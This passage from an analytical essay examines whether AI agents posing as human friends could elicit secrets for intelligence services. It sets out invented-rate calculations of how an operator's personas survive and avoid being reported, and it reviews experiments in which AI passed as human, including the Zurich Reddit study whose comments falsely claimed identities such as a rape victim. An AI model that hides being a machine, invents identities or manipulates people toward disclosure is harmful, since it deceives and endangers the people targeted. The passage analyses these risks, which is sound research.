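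At some point a human officer may need to take over, as one does in SCSP's fictional scenario. Scam gangs already divide the work this way. In a Myanmar division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with victims or built up their trust. Once a victim trusted them, these workers had to pass the victim to senior staff, who handled the money. Insiders said this last stage was short and decisive, and too important to leave to automation.

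Ruth would be harder to hand over to a human officer than a scam victim, who can keep typing to what looks like the same person. An officer who meets Ruth as her friend of eight months has to resemble the photographs and know the shared jokes from a thousand messages. The officer could come as the friend's colleague instead, but would then have to earn some of her trust again. Either way, the operation now involves a face, a journey and perhaps a payment, which are all easier to investigate than a chat.

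### What small disclosures add up to

Suppose the service also wants to know when the first submarine with the new pumps will go to sea. The date is secret. Four people, each with a different online friend, make these remarks:

- Ruth says she will be working weekends until the tests finish at the end of May.
- A purchasing clerk at her company complains that some crates must reach the dockyard by 20 June.
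- A crane driver at the dockyard mentions that the covered dock will be empty from the middle of August.
- A sailor is sorry that he will miss his daughter's birthday on 12 September.

Each remark is harmless alone, but together they suggest that the submarine will get its pumps in early summer and sail between mid-August and 12 September. Four human officers might never compare notes about a birthday, but software could compare all the notes from every friendship each night.

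Lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. Just Security quotes the legal scholar David Pozen, who traced the theory's history in 2005, as saying that pieces of information with little or no use alone can become significant in combination. Jaffer (2010) considers this uncontroversial as a statement of fact in *The Mosaic Theory*. People dispute governments' use of it as an argument, for instance to refuse requests for documents.

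American officials have worried about this problem since at least the 1950s. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on US secrecy rules, quotes 1959 guidance from the Atomic Energy Commission. The guidance says secrets can emerge by association, when someone connects ordinary technical data with a particular programme, or by quantity, when enough minor shipping records reveal a total. The submarine's sailing date emerges by association. If the clerk mentioned every crate for a year, the service could also count the pumps and use that count to estimate the number of submarines.

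The chapter argues against classifying a plain collection of unclassified facts, because an adversary can collect the same facts. It argues that if the whole picture is secret, at least one piece of it should be too. In its hypothetical example, the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, so officials have to decide whether to classify a list of 23, or 499. Obama's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation if it reveals an additional connection that meets the usual standards for secrecy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Navy told its classifiers to consider doing so because of the large volume of data the Navy stores and transmits. However, no government can classify personal feelings, such as a sailor's regret about a birthday.

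The chapter treats compilations differently when an expert has chosen the pieces or added insight. Choosing those four remarks from thousands takes this kind of judgment, and an agent that could do it cheaply would make idle chat more valuable to a spy. The agent would also find patterns that aren't there, because the more remarks it compares, the more coincidences it will turn up. The sailor, for example, might be going on a training course.

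An agent could test the guess by collecting more information. Du and colleagues describe research in which several agents each ask a person for different information and combine the answers into a profile. But if four friends all started asking about September, they would give an investigator the same clue as the five who asked about the test rig.

### Illustration 1: surviving a thousand messages

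The three calculations that follow use invented rates. They show how the risks depend on one another and don't describe any real operation.

Suppose each message the agent sends has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a slip that ends the friendship, such as calling Ruth by another target's name. The chance of getting through one message is then 0.999. If the messages are independent, meaning that a slip in one makes a slip in another no more or less likely, the chance of getting through 1,000 is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

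0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each message has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a mistake that ends the friendship, about 37 percent of friendships survive 1,000 messages, or a little over three months at ten messages a day. If the chance falls to 0.01 percent, about 90 percent survive (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). An agent with the higher error rate may still look excellent in a short test.

Real targets forgive many slips, though. Participants in Gressel's week-long experiment accepted simple excuses when the agent forgot a name or introduced itself twice. If Ruth overlooks nine slips in ten, an agent that slips in 0.1 percent of its messages has a 0.01 percent chance of losing her with each message, and the survival figure returns to 90 percent.

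The slip rate may also rise over time, because a longer history gives the persona more to contradict. Suppose the chance of a fatal slip starts at zero and climbs steadily to 0.2 percent by message 1,000. About 37 percent of friendships would survive to that point, the same as at a constant 0.1 percent. If the risk kept climbing at the same pace, only about 2 percent would reach message 2,000, compared with about 14 percent at the constant rate. Growing affection could lower the risk, however, since people excuse more in a friend than in a stranger.

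Slips are probably not independent either, because a bad entry in the memory file can cause several with one person and none with anyone else. If half the friendships never go wrong and the other half have a 0.2 percent chance of a fatal slip per message, the average is still 0.1 percent, but about 57 percent of the friendships survive. Uneven errors therefore help the operator, as long as they affect different friendships at different times. A fault in shared software could damage all the friendships in the same week.

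### Illustration 2: the chance that somebody reports it

Suppose each target has a 1 percent chance of reporting the contact to an employer, a platform or the police. If targets act independently, the chance of at least one report is about 18 percent with 20 targets (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 50 percent with 69. With 1,000 targets, it is over 99.99 percent, and the operator should expect about ten reports.

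| Targets | Chance of at least one report | Expected number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |

To run 1,000 friendships at the same overall risk as 20, the operator would have to cut each target's chance of reporting to about 0.02 percent.

Targets don't act independently, because people who work together hear the same security briefing and talk to one another. In an extreme case, 1,000 targets might belong to 20 workplaces, where either everyone reports or nobody does. If each workplace has a 1 percent chance of reporting, the overall risk is 18 percent again. Most real groups would fall between this case and full independence, so the simple calculation probably overstates the chance of a first report. It also understates how many reports might follow, because a warning to one office can prompt several people to come forward.

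A report may also lead nowhere, as happened when people posted doubts about Robin Sage. If one report in ten leads to an investigation, the chance of at least one investigation is about 2 percent with 20 targets and 63 percent with 1,000.

How much the operator loses when one agent is exposed depends on what the friendships have in common. Investigators can look for other accounts that share its servers, payment methods, registration details or photographs. Agents may also share more than human officers do. If they all run on one model with similar instructions, they may have the same favourite phrases, tell similar stories about their childhoods and respond to an awkward question in the same way. Investigators could then compare the exposed agent's messages with those from other accounts.

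Something like this has happened to operations run by people. In late 2021, someone used LinkedIn to recruit Alexander Csergo, an Australian businessman living in Shanghai, who wrote reports for cash. In 2026, a court sentenced him to more than three years in prison for reckless foreign interference. Police investigating the alleged spies obtained their LinkedIn account records. Information Age's *Chinese spies use LinkedIn to target Australian officials* (2026) describes how the broadcaster ABC then found that the accounts had contacted nearly 60 people between 2016 and 2025, including government officials and retired police officers. The 13 American websites also went down together. An official quoted by the Justice Department said Chinese intelligence had used AI-generated content in the scheme.

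Some of the activity in the Australian accounts went back ten years, which also shows how long a small operation can last. An operator could try to keep the advantages of both sizes by splitting 1,000 targets into 50 groups of 20 that share nothing. If each target had a 1 percent chance of making a report, about nine groups would have at least one report. The operator might lose the around 180 friendships in those groups and keep the other 820. But 50 groups need 50 sets of accounts and records, and people to run them, which uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save. The groups also aren't fully separate if they all rely on the same model.

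### Illustration 3: ten thousand approaches

A large operation, such as one in which an agent approaches 10,000 people in marine engineering, might still be worth the risk if it found enough useful people.

| Stage | Assumed rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Approached | | 10,000 |
| Reply | 10% of those approached | 1,000 |
| Stay in contact for months | 10% of those who reply | 100 |
| Have access to the wanted information | 5% of those who stay | 5 |

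Contacting more people helps most with getting replies and lasting contact. A human team could hardly write to 10,000 people and then keep up 100 friendships, but software could do both. If the service wants something that many people know, such as which suppliers are running late, half of those 100 friendships might be useful. Contacting 20,000 people would then give it about 100 useful friendships instead of 50.

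Access works differently because the agent can't create it by talking. If only 40 people know how much noise the newest pumps make, and 1 percent of those approached become lasting contacts, writing to all 40 has about a 33 percent chance of producing at least one lasting contact. Messaging another 10,000 people wouldn't directly raise that chance. The service would do better to learn more about those 40 or send a human to approach them.

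The table is also based on the assumption that people with access behave like everyone else. They have usually had more security training, so they may be less willing to talk to strangers. At the assumed rate, 500 of the 10,000 people approached would have access. If they are half as likely to reply and half as likely to stay in contact, the five useful friendships fall to about one. A job advert can have the opposite effect, as Dickson Yeo's did, because it attracts people who want to sell what they know.

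People who ignore the agent still add to the risk that someone will report it. If the agent approaches 10,000 people and each has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63 percent. Most of that risk comes from people who were never going to be useful.

The 95 lasting friends without access may still be useful because they know other people. In the Australian case, an employee of the government's trade agency told one of the accounts that he couldn't accept payment, but offered to introduce the sender to others in his professional network. An introduction from a colleague could reach one of the 40 people who would have ignored a stranger. It would also give an investigator a way to trace the operation from one target to the next.

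## What intelligence practitioners expect

Those three calculations used invented rates because no intelligence service publishes real ones. Former intelligence officers can't supply them either, but they have spent years watching people decide whether to trust a stranger, and several have written about which parts of their work they expect AI to do. The two fullest public accounts are *The Digital Case Officer*, which SCSP published in September 2025, and Mulligan's article of March 2026. SCSP wants American agencies to build AI case officers, and Mulligan thinks AI will make human sources more valuable, but these positions are more compatible than they sound.

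### The forecast from SCSP's workshops

SCSP began holding workshops in early 2025 with experts from American intelligence agencies, former officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry. It combined their views with its own research to forecast the next one to three years. The participants it names include several former CIA officers, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, two people from the Claude developer Anthropic, and Aaron Brown, a former CIA case officer who now runs an AI start-up called Lumbra. These people know intelligence work or the technology, but SCSP gives no probabilities, doesn't say where the participants disagreed and describes no trial of the system it envisions.

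SCSP's fictional scenario for 2028, written by a language model, follows a case officer who takes over an AI system's online conversation with a foreign researcher. The system, MARA, picks out the researcher, codenamed ALMOND, who has posted anonymous doubts about the ethics of national research and seems frustrated and withdrawn. The officer authorises the first message and later poses as a corporate recruiter to meet ALMOND. During the meeting MARA sends the officer prompts through a wearable device, and afterwards it drafts her report. That evening MARA finds signs that another AI may be manipulating ALMOND.

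The story shows how former officers might divide the work between a person and a machine, but it isn't evidence that a real target would open up within a week, as ALMOND does. Even with Jonathan Toebbe, who had volunteered, the FBI needed six months of email.

SCSP's best-known claim is that AI could simultaneously manage "hundreds" of developmental conversations, the friendly exchanges that come before any recruitment. Elsewhere in the document the number is "dozens", and its recommendations have one officer overseeing dozens of such efforts. Neither number comes from a test. Software can send that many messages. But SCSP also expects it never to forget a detail or slip up in a false story, and Gressel's research agent forgot things within a week.

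Supervision sets another limit. If an agent keeps up 300 conversations and sends ten messages a day in each, an officer who spends ten seconds on each message needs more than eight hours a day to read them all, not counting the replies. In an operation with hundreds of friendships, therefore, nobody reads most of what the agent writes.

### The rule that a human must decide

SCSP says an accountable person must make the most serious decisions. It takes this principle of "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons. A human would have to approve the final choice of a target, the decision to recruit, any high-risk task for a source, and any action with significant legal, diplomatic or moral risk. The main reason is that recruitment can get a source killed, and a machine can't answer for that to Congress or to an internal inquiry. SCSP also worries that an AI agent might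 decide that exploiting a target's bereavement is the most efficient way to recruit them, or might pretend to be in love.

Under this rule, once a person has approved Ruth as a target, an agent could befriend her for months without further permission, because the next fixed checkpoint is the decision to recruit her. If the service only wants her to chat about the test rig, the agent never reaches that checkpoint. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) imagine giving AI more autonomy in *Emergent Intelligence*, another article in the CIA's journal. In the last of their three stages, AI finds and exploits opportunities to influence adversaries by itself, while people oversee it and keep the final decisions. Their concept paper is about influence, not recruitment, and they say the concept relies on substantial advances in AI.

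SCSP wrote its rule for American agencies. A hostile service does not have to follow it, but might adopt a similar rule because a clumsy pitch can expose an operation.

### What SCSP expects of rival states

An appendix to SCSP's report compares four countries, using press articles and company research.

| Country | SCSP's view | Main evidence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| China | Uses AI to make up for having fewer officers with overseas experience | Military research on AI for every stage of intelligence work, including a database that maps human sources; fake LinkedIn profiles, many of them "likely" with AI-generated pictures |
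| Russia | Relies on experienced officers and gives AI a supporting role | Propagandists who largely gave up generative AI by 2024 because the results were poor or easily exposed; military hackers who used language models to research satellites and radar |
| Iran | Uses AI to produce more, and more convincing, approaches, while people choose and pressure the targets | AI-written phishing emails; operatives who posed online as Israeli recruiters |
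| North Korea | Uses AI to get more out of a small pool of hackers and spies | Hackers who used language models to study think tanks and draft phishing messages; a reported new unit for AI hacking |

Most of this evidence concerns phishing, propaganda and hacking, although SCSP says its study leaves out cyberoperations. None of it shows an AI agent keeping up a friendship with a target. SCSP writes that automated replies could be among the tools Iran uses, but this is a guess. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks threats to governments and businesses, reports that Iranian groups have used generative AI in targeted phishing and social engineering.

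SCSP also has a reason to make the threat sound close. It urges the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency to start pilot projects, suggests that the CIA lend its digital case officer to other agencies, and warns that services which fail to act risk becoming irrelevant. Some of the people it consulted work for companies that could sell the technology. The forecast could still be right, since the people who would build such a system are among the few who know what it could do. But statements that don't serve these interests are more credible, such as the one about Russian propagandists giving up on generative AI. SCSP's insistence that spying will always need people doesn't gain credibility in this way, because it suits the former case officers who took part.

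### Why Mulligan expects human sources to gain value

Mulligan argues from published research and his years as a case officer in Latin America. He explicitly assumes that AI keeps improving, that it doesn't wipe out or subjugate humanity, and that people still have access to some secrets. He gives three reasons why human intelligence will matter more, and says each could hold even if the others failed.

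The first is that AI will make technical collection cheap for everyone. Only countries with space programmes used to have satellite pictures, but now anyone can order them. When every government has similar pictures and intercepts, the advantage goes to those that can get the remaining secrets, such as what a foreign leader intends or what is on a computer with no outside connection. He compares this with betting on horses. Gamblers who used statistics in the 1980s made fortunes, but the odds now reflect those statistics, and the edge is going back to people with a feel for horses.

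His second reason is that AI will flood electronic channels with false material. Suppose a country adds ten fake phone calls for every real one worth intercepting. An eavesdropper can record them all without knowing which are real, but a source inside the ministry may know.

Third, people will have less reason to trust electronic messages. Mulligan can believe a friend who tells him face to face that he needs money, but the same plea by email is more likely to be a scam. Officers may go back to brief meetings and to dead drops, in which one person leaves an item at an agreed place for another to collect. Mulligan makes the same case more briefly in The Cipher Brief's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World*, a reply to a newspaper column predicting that human spies in the field would become rare.

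Mulligan has a stake in his conclusion too, as a former case officer telling readers of the CIA's journal that case officers will matter more. His first two reasons are still persuasive about the value of human sources, but they don't establish who, or what, will recruit those sources. If a person inside a ministry becomes more valuable as a source, a hostile service gains more by finding one and has more reason to try automated recruitment.

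The horse-racing comparison also weakens his argument in one respect. If agents make online friendships easy for every service to form, then by his own reasoning those friendships would stop giving anyone an advantage. The parts of human intelligence that remain hard to obtain, such as a source who takes real risks for an officer she has met, would keep their value.

### Can trust be built without a human?

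The SCSP report contradicts itself on whether AI can build trust. Its summary says AI can hold long conversations "to build rapport and trust", but a few lines earlier it lists the ability to build trust among qualities "that algorithms cannot replicate". The contradiction probably arises because the capabilities chapter deliberately imagines what would be possible if technology were the only limit, and the summary leaves out that condition. This explains the conflict better than a distinction between befriending a target and persuading them to betray their country, since the report also describes AI delivering recruitment pitches.

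SCSP relies on Richard Moore, then head of the British foreign intelligence service, MI6, for the claim that trust needs a person. In *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, Moore (2023) said there would always be a bond "that allows one person genuinely to confide in another". He thought some relationships would stay "uniquely, stubbornly human". SCSP doesn't quote his concession that digital tools might come to predict human behaviour better than people can.

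In the same Prague speech, Moore invited Russians appalled by the war in Ukraine to contact his service, so he could hardly have told them that a machine might answer. Moore's predecessor, Alex Younger, had said in a 2018 speech published by MI6 that human intelligence would still be needed in an era of AI. Moore's successor said much the same in Metreweli (2025), *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, promising that AI would "augment, not replace" human skills. Younger spoke four years before ChatGPT was released. Because the service's position has changed so little despite the large changes in the technology since then, it looks more like an institutional belief than a judgement about what current models can do.

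Station HYPO's *How the spy game will work when there’s no place to hide* (2025) reproduces the column Mulligan was answering, for which David Ignatius of the Washington Post interviewed former CIA officers now working at technology companies. Brown described a "Case Officer in a Box", a portable device running a language model that could question a source in any language. Cooper Wimmer, a former CIA recruiter, said that "no one is going to put their life in the hands of a bot". He thought a source would suspect a trick by their own country's spies. Brown agreed that recruiting a spy would probably always take a human.

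But Wimmer is talking about a source who knows the case officer is a machine, and Ruth doesn't know that hers is. She can feel the bond Moore describes towards a persona, as the man who exchanged photographs with Mia Ash may have done. Experiments can test whether an AI can produce that feeling. Nobody in Wimmer's position has explained why an AI posing as a human would fail for the same reason as one the source knows is a machine.

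Mulligan writes that in "specific, bounded settings" the best models already rival humans at persuasion. He considers the possible objection that AI writing will always sound inhuman and that people will come to despise it, but rejects it because he doubts that AI writing will always sound inhuman. But he said in an interview for Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work* (2026) that spying would need a "real, essential human element" for the foreseeable future.

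Mulligan reconciles these views by having the model advise the officer. It could suggest what to say to a source, which subjects to avoid and how to dress, perhaps through a hidden earpiece. The officer would still have plenty to do in a meeting, but would add very little to a text conversation by copying out the model's suggestions. Mulligan doesn't say why the model couldn't send them itself.

The former officers' doubts are most convincing when a source knows she is committing espionage. She will want to know who will get her family out if something goes wrong, and she may want proof, as Toebbe did. A persona can make such promises, but someone has to be able to keep them. The doubts are much less convincing for the earlier stages, and for elicitation, where Ruth only has to enjoy the conversation.

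### Will people stop trusting online contact?

Mulligan supports his third reason with a simple model. In it, Diane has some belief about whether an attack will come tomorrow, and someone tells her that it will. Part of what she hears reflects the truth and part is persuasion, but she can't separate them. The better the speaker is at persuasion, the less she should change her mind.

Invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose Diane puts the chance of an attack at 30 percent. She would get a convincing warning 80 percent of the time if an attack were coming and 20 percent of the time if it were not. When a warning arrives, she should raise her estimate to about 63 percent:

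(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

If AI made convincing false warnings so common that she would get one 70 percent of the time when no attack was coming, the same message should raise her estimate of the chance of an attack only from 30 to about 33 percent.

This model describes what Diane *ought* to do, but actual behaviour in 2026 looks different. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, which found that Israel had arrested at least 70 citizens on suspicion of spying for Iran within a few months. Nearly all had been approached through social media and paid in cryptocurrency. Most were young, and none had access to classified information. The arrests show that online recruitment still works on some people, at least among those with little valuable information to sell. They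 don't show how many people ignored the same approaches, and recruits who want money may not need to trust anyone very much.

Liber (2026), in *Selected Aspects of Intelligence Services’ Recruitment of Sources in Online Environments*, argues that online recruitment becomes more important to intelligence services as people move more of their lives online, and that the main defence is to teach likely targets how it works. If he is right, distrust will come from training and will be uneven. Ruth's employer may warn her every year, while the crane driver at the dockyard gets no warning.

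Distrust also depends on what the stranger wants. Mulligan's example is a friend asking for money, when people have the most reason to be careful. Someone who asks Ruth how her week went makes no claim for her to check. The distrust Mulligan predicts could hurt an intelligence service more when it has to decide whether to believe a source it has never met.

### The recruiter and the fabricator

Intelligence services have always had to deal with people who sell them invented secrets. Mulligan thinks AI will make this fraud easier, because few people have the skill to keep up a false story through repeated questioning, and a language model can supply that skill. Convincing forged photographs and documents used to require the help of another intelligence agency, but now anyone can make them.

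If allegations by Israeli prosecutors are true, Iranian intelligence has already paid for material produced by public chatbots. Ynet's *Two brothers charged with spying for Iran* reports that two brothers in their twenties are accused of contacting an Iranian operative on Telegram in 2025, posing as an intelligence soldier and using AI to fabricate documents. The Jerusalem Post reports that they allegedly received more than 100,000 shekels and that the main suspect used ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. He also allegedly passed on a list of strategic sites in Iran that he had found with AI and Google Maps. Another Jerusalem Post report describes a defendant accused of using AI to forge two documents bearing the Israeli flag for a foreign handler.

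AI can help the buyer as well. Mulligan suggests letting an AI officer hold the first conversation with walk-ins, most of whom are unhelpful or dangerous. He cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers by their faces with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to be less accurate in the field. SCSP expects a digital case officer to check a source's reports in real time against everything headquarters knows.

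Even a test that is right 98 percent of the time about both genuine sources and fabricators would not be enough if fabricators became common. If 1,000 people claim to have secrets and only 20 do, the test passes about 20 genuine sources and 20 fabricators, so about half the people the service then pays are inventing their reports. A test that is right 90 percent of the time passes 18 genuine sources and 98 fabricators.

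The fabricator therefore gains most from operations that advertise for sources and pay them, especially when nobody meets the applicant. The recruiter gains most from unpaid friendships, because Ruth isn't selling information and has no reason to invent it. That changes if she reports her friend, because her security department could then use a language model to write her side of the correspondence and keep it up as easily as the service does.

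### A sceptic on prediction

Practitioners agree most readily that AI will help services find potential sources. Ewbank (2024), in an Aspen Institute paper, called human intelligence vital but thought AI could identify possible sources and map their routines. By October 2026, several European services were testing a tool to help find recruits inside Russian intelligence, according to Intelligence Online's *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes* (2026). The tool uses data from Bauman University in Moscow, which the publication calls the school of Russian military intelligence.

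In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, gives reasons to expect less from such tools, although his subject is strategic surprise, not recruitment. He argues that AI often lacks the most important data and that a system trained on the past will miss unprecedented events. In 1962, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had put no offensive missiles in Cuba. American spy planes had not flown over the island for 38 days, and the Soviets had never done such a thing before. Brenner also notes that people, unlike the weather, react to predictions.

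The same problems would affect a system like MARA. Its examples of spies would mostly be people who were caught, and most frustrated researchers never betray anyone. Once a ministry learns that rival services search for posts that express disillusionment, it can publish fake ones and see who responds.

Brenner's doubts do not extend to AI's skill in conversation. He says AI can already change people's political views and expects later systems to be "wonderfully persuasive". An agent that is poor at predicting who will talk could still learn a great deal from those who do, since it can tolerate many wrong guesses.

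## Experiments in which an AI posed as a human friend

An agent can only learn from people who are willing to talk to it, and researchers have begun to measure how readily people trust an AI they believe is human. Gressel and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Ruth's situation. They had learned from interviews with scam-compound insiders that most of the staff work on friendly, mostly scripted texting, so they tested that part of the work.

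From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on a victim's chat history. A few gangs were trying out systems that let one worker chat with several victims at once. Nobody described a gang that had handed a whole friendship over to an AI agent, so the researchers built an agent to try it.

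### A week with two strangers

Researchers recruited volunteers around a university for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an agent running on Anthropic and OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025. The volunteers believed both were people. Both partners kept the conversation platonic and followed a week-long plan based on scammers' training material. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app.

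Ten of the 22 people who finished the study installed the AI's app (reported as 46 percent), while four installed the human's (18 percent). In questionnaires about each partner, the volunteers also rated the AI higher on every measure, although two of the differences could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Example of what it covers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Being able to confide in the partner | 0.004 |
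| Connection | Feeling less lonely after talking | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Expecting the partner to keep promises | 0.076 |
| Trust online | Feeling comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | The average of these measures | 0.007 |

The question most relevant to an intelligence service, whether people feel comfortable sharing personal details, belongs to the scale with the weakest result. But the volunteers sent between 70 and 80 percent of their messages to the AI. One called it a very good listener, and another described the chats as "almost addictive". Twenty of the 22 correctly guessed which partner was the AI, but only after the researchers revealed that there had been one.

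Ten of the 22 people installed the AI's app, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 65 percent. The comparison between the partners also depends on how many people installed both apps, which Gressel and colleagues don't report. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the people who installed only one app split six to zero in favor of the AI. A split that uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time if the partner made no difference. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four, and one at least that uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time.

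Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out because they lacked time or interest. A spy would count them as failures. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the AI's success rate would fall to 31 percent and the human's to 13 percent.

The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and texted as part of their jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat. An experienced case officer would be much harder for the AI to beat, but nobody has published that comparison.

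The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its persona claimed to have helped improve. Some people may have installed the second app as a favour to a friend, or because they preferred it. Swapping the apps between the partners would have settled this.

The setting helped both partners, because the volunteers had agreed to make friends with strangers and their partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. Ruth, by contrast, would have no reason to answer a message from a stranger. In the invented example of 10,000 approaches, 99 percent failed before a lasting friendship began. This experiment started after that point, and the instruction to chat every day kept the friendships going.

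### From an app to a secret

The app request resembles some of the requests spies make. The AI in the experiment got ten people to install unfamiliar software within a week, while the operators behind Marcella Flores spent months getting one man to open a file. The AI's request included a shortened web link, which hides the address it leads to. But the app was available from ordinary app stores, so the volunteers had less reason to worry than someone opening an attachment at work.

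The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether people would reveal secrets. The volunteers risked a few minutes of their time, while Ruth would break her employer's rules, and possibly the law, by describing the acoustic results. She has been trained not to, and she knows that doing so could harm other people. Someone who would do a friend a small favour might still refuse to reveal a secret. At most, the request involving the app resembles a case officer's first request, for an internal telephone directory.

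Elicitation doesn't require asking for a favour, so the questionnaires may be more relevant to it than the app. Someone who feels she can confide in a friend may mention a broken test rig at work without being asked. But people who feel able to confide may not do so, and the researchers measured trust and compliance, not how much people revealed about their work. A future study could give volunteers an invented secret, pay them to keep it, and count how many tell their new friend.

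### Why people felt closer to the AI

A larger study suggests that the result of the week-long experiment was not due only to its staff, who may have been dull to talk to. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 German university students exchange answers with a partner for 15 minutes. The questions, which were small talk for some students and more personal for others, came from a standard procedure for making strangers feel close quickly.

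Participants had no live partner and saw only prewritten answers. Six students had written one set in a laboratory, and an old Google model playing six fictional students had written the other. When participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real people after the personal questions. This seems to be because the AI's answers contained more self-disclosure, meaning more words about the self, feelings and relationships.

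Participants felt less close to their partner and wrote shorter answers when the researchers labelled the partner as an AI, but some closeness remained. A spy therefore gains by hiding that the partner is an AI, and Cooper Wimmer's doubts about bots may not apply to a bot that passes as human.

The procedure was unfair to the human writers in that they couldn't react to what their partner said, which is much of what makes a person good company. But the AI's answers were fixed too, so it did better without remembering or adapting to anyone. An AI persona can always return a confidence with one of its own, because its troubles are invented. A human officer can also invent troubles, but has to do it convincingly with every target.

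### The secret experiment on Reddit

The people in both experiments had agreed to take part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested AI on users of r/ChangeMyView without their consent. In this Reddit forum, which has almost four million members, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who changes their mind awards the commenter a "delta".

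The team's Reddit accounts posted AI-written comments without disclosing that AI had written them. A researcher checked each comment before it was posted. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unsigned summary of the results, describes three types of comment. The first type was based only on the user's post. The second also drew on the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had guessed from earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas, which users award to comments that change their view.

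| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with guessed personal details | 18% |
| AI with the post alone | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The comparison with human users favours the AI. The software wrote 16 drafts and posted the best one, while many human commenters reply casually. The team also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts it commented on, because it left out posts that users later deleted. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's rates would fall by about half, though they would probably still be higher than the human rate.

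A delta is also easy to give, and it doesn't show whether the change of mind lasts. Unlike Ruth, the people who award deltas have asked strangers to change their minds, and they are responding to a single comment rather than to a friend. More relevant to espionage, the accounts posted among real people for four months and, according to the researchers, no user raised a concern that the comments came from AI. The forum's moderators found out because the researchers told them.

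The moderators announced the experiment publicly in April 2025, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes what followed. The accounts had claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, among others. The moderators objected that the team had manipulated people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against AI comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Mulligan expects this loss of trust on a larger scale.

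The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had earlier given the team non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

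The objections about consent seem right, because the researchers could have asked the moderators first, and expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

 The dispute also limits the evidence, because the results never went through peer review and no one can ethically repeat the experiment.

Reddit let the moderators release the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. In 43 percent, the AI falsely claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience of trauma. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience and 75 percent to outside authorities such as laws or research, while only 4 percent claimed formal credentials. Some disagreement or correction appeared in 93 percent of the comments.

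Earlier studies of the same forum had found that most human comments made no claim to authority. But Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the AI's comments with human replies to the same posts, so some of the gap may come from differences in topic. They also used a language model to label the comments. They checked 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic errors, but they tested its biased-reasoning labels much more thoroughly.

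The released comments don't show which version of the AI wrote them, so the analysis can't establish whether the invented identities won people over. Claims of authority may even have made the comments less persuasive. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 argue with people and recorded their beliefs after each message. Appeals to authority were associated with smaller changes in belief, both among 32 of their own participants and in 750 older debates. This correlation may not be causal, since the model may have cited authorities more often when someone was already resisting. About half of the people whose beliefs they tracked barely changed their minds.

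A spy's persona claims expertise mainly to explain its curiosity, and that can work without changing Ruth's opinion about anything.

### Does tailoring help?

On Reddit, guessing users' personal details made almost no difference, with success rates of 18 and 17 percent, well within each other's margins of error. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports a similar result from two large studies in *Science* and *Nature*, which traced the AI's influence to the number of factual claims it made, some of them false, and not to tailored arguments. However, Jaidka and Ahmed cite an earlier randomised trial in which an AI given participants' personal details changed more minds than human opponents did, and lost some of that advantage without the details.

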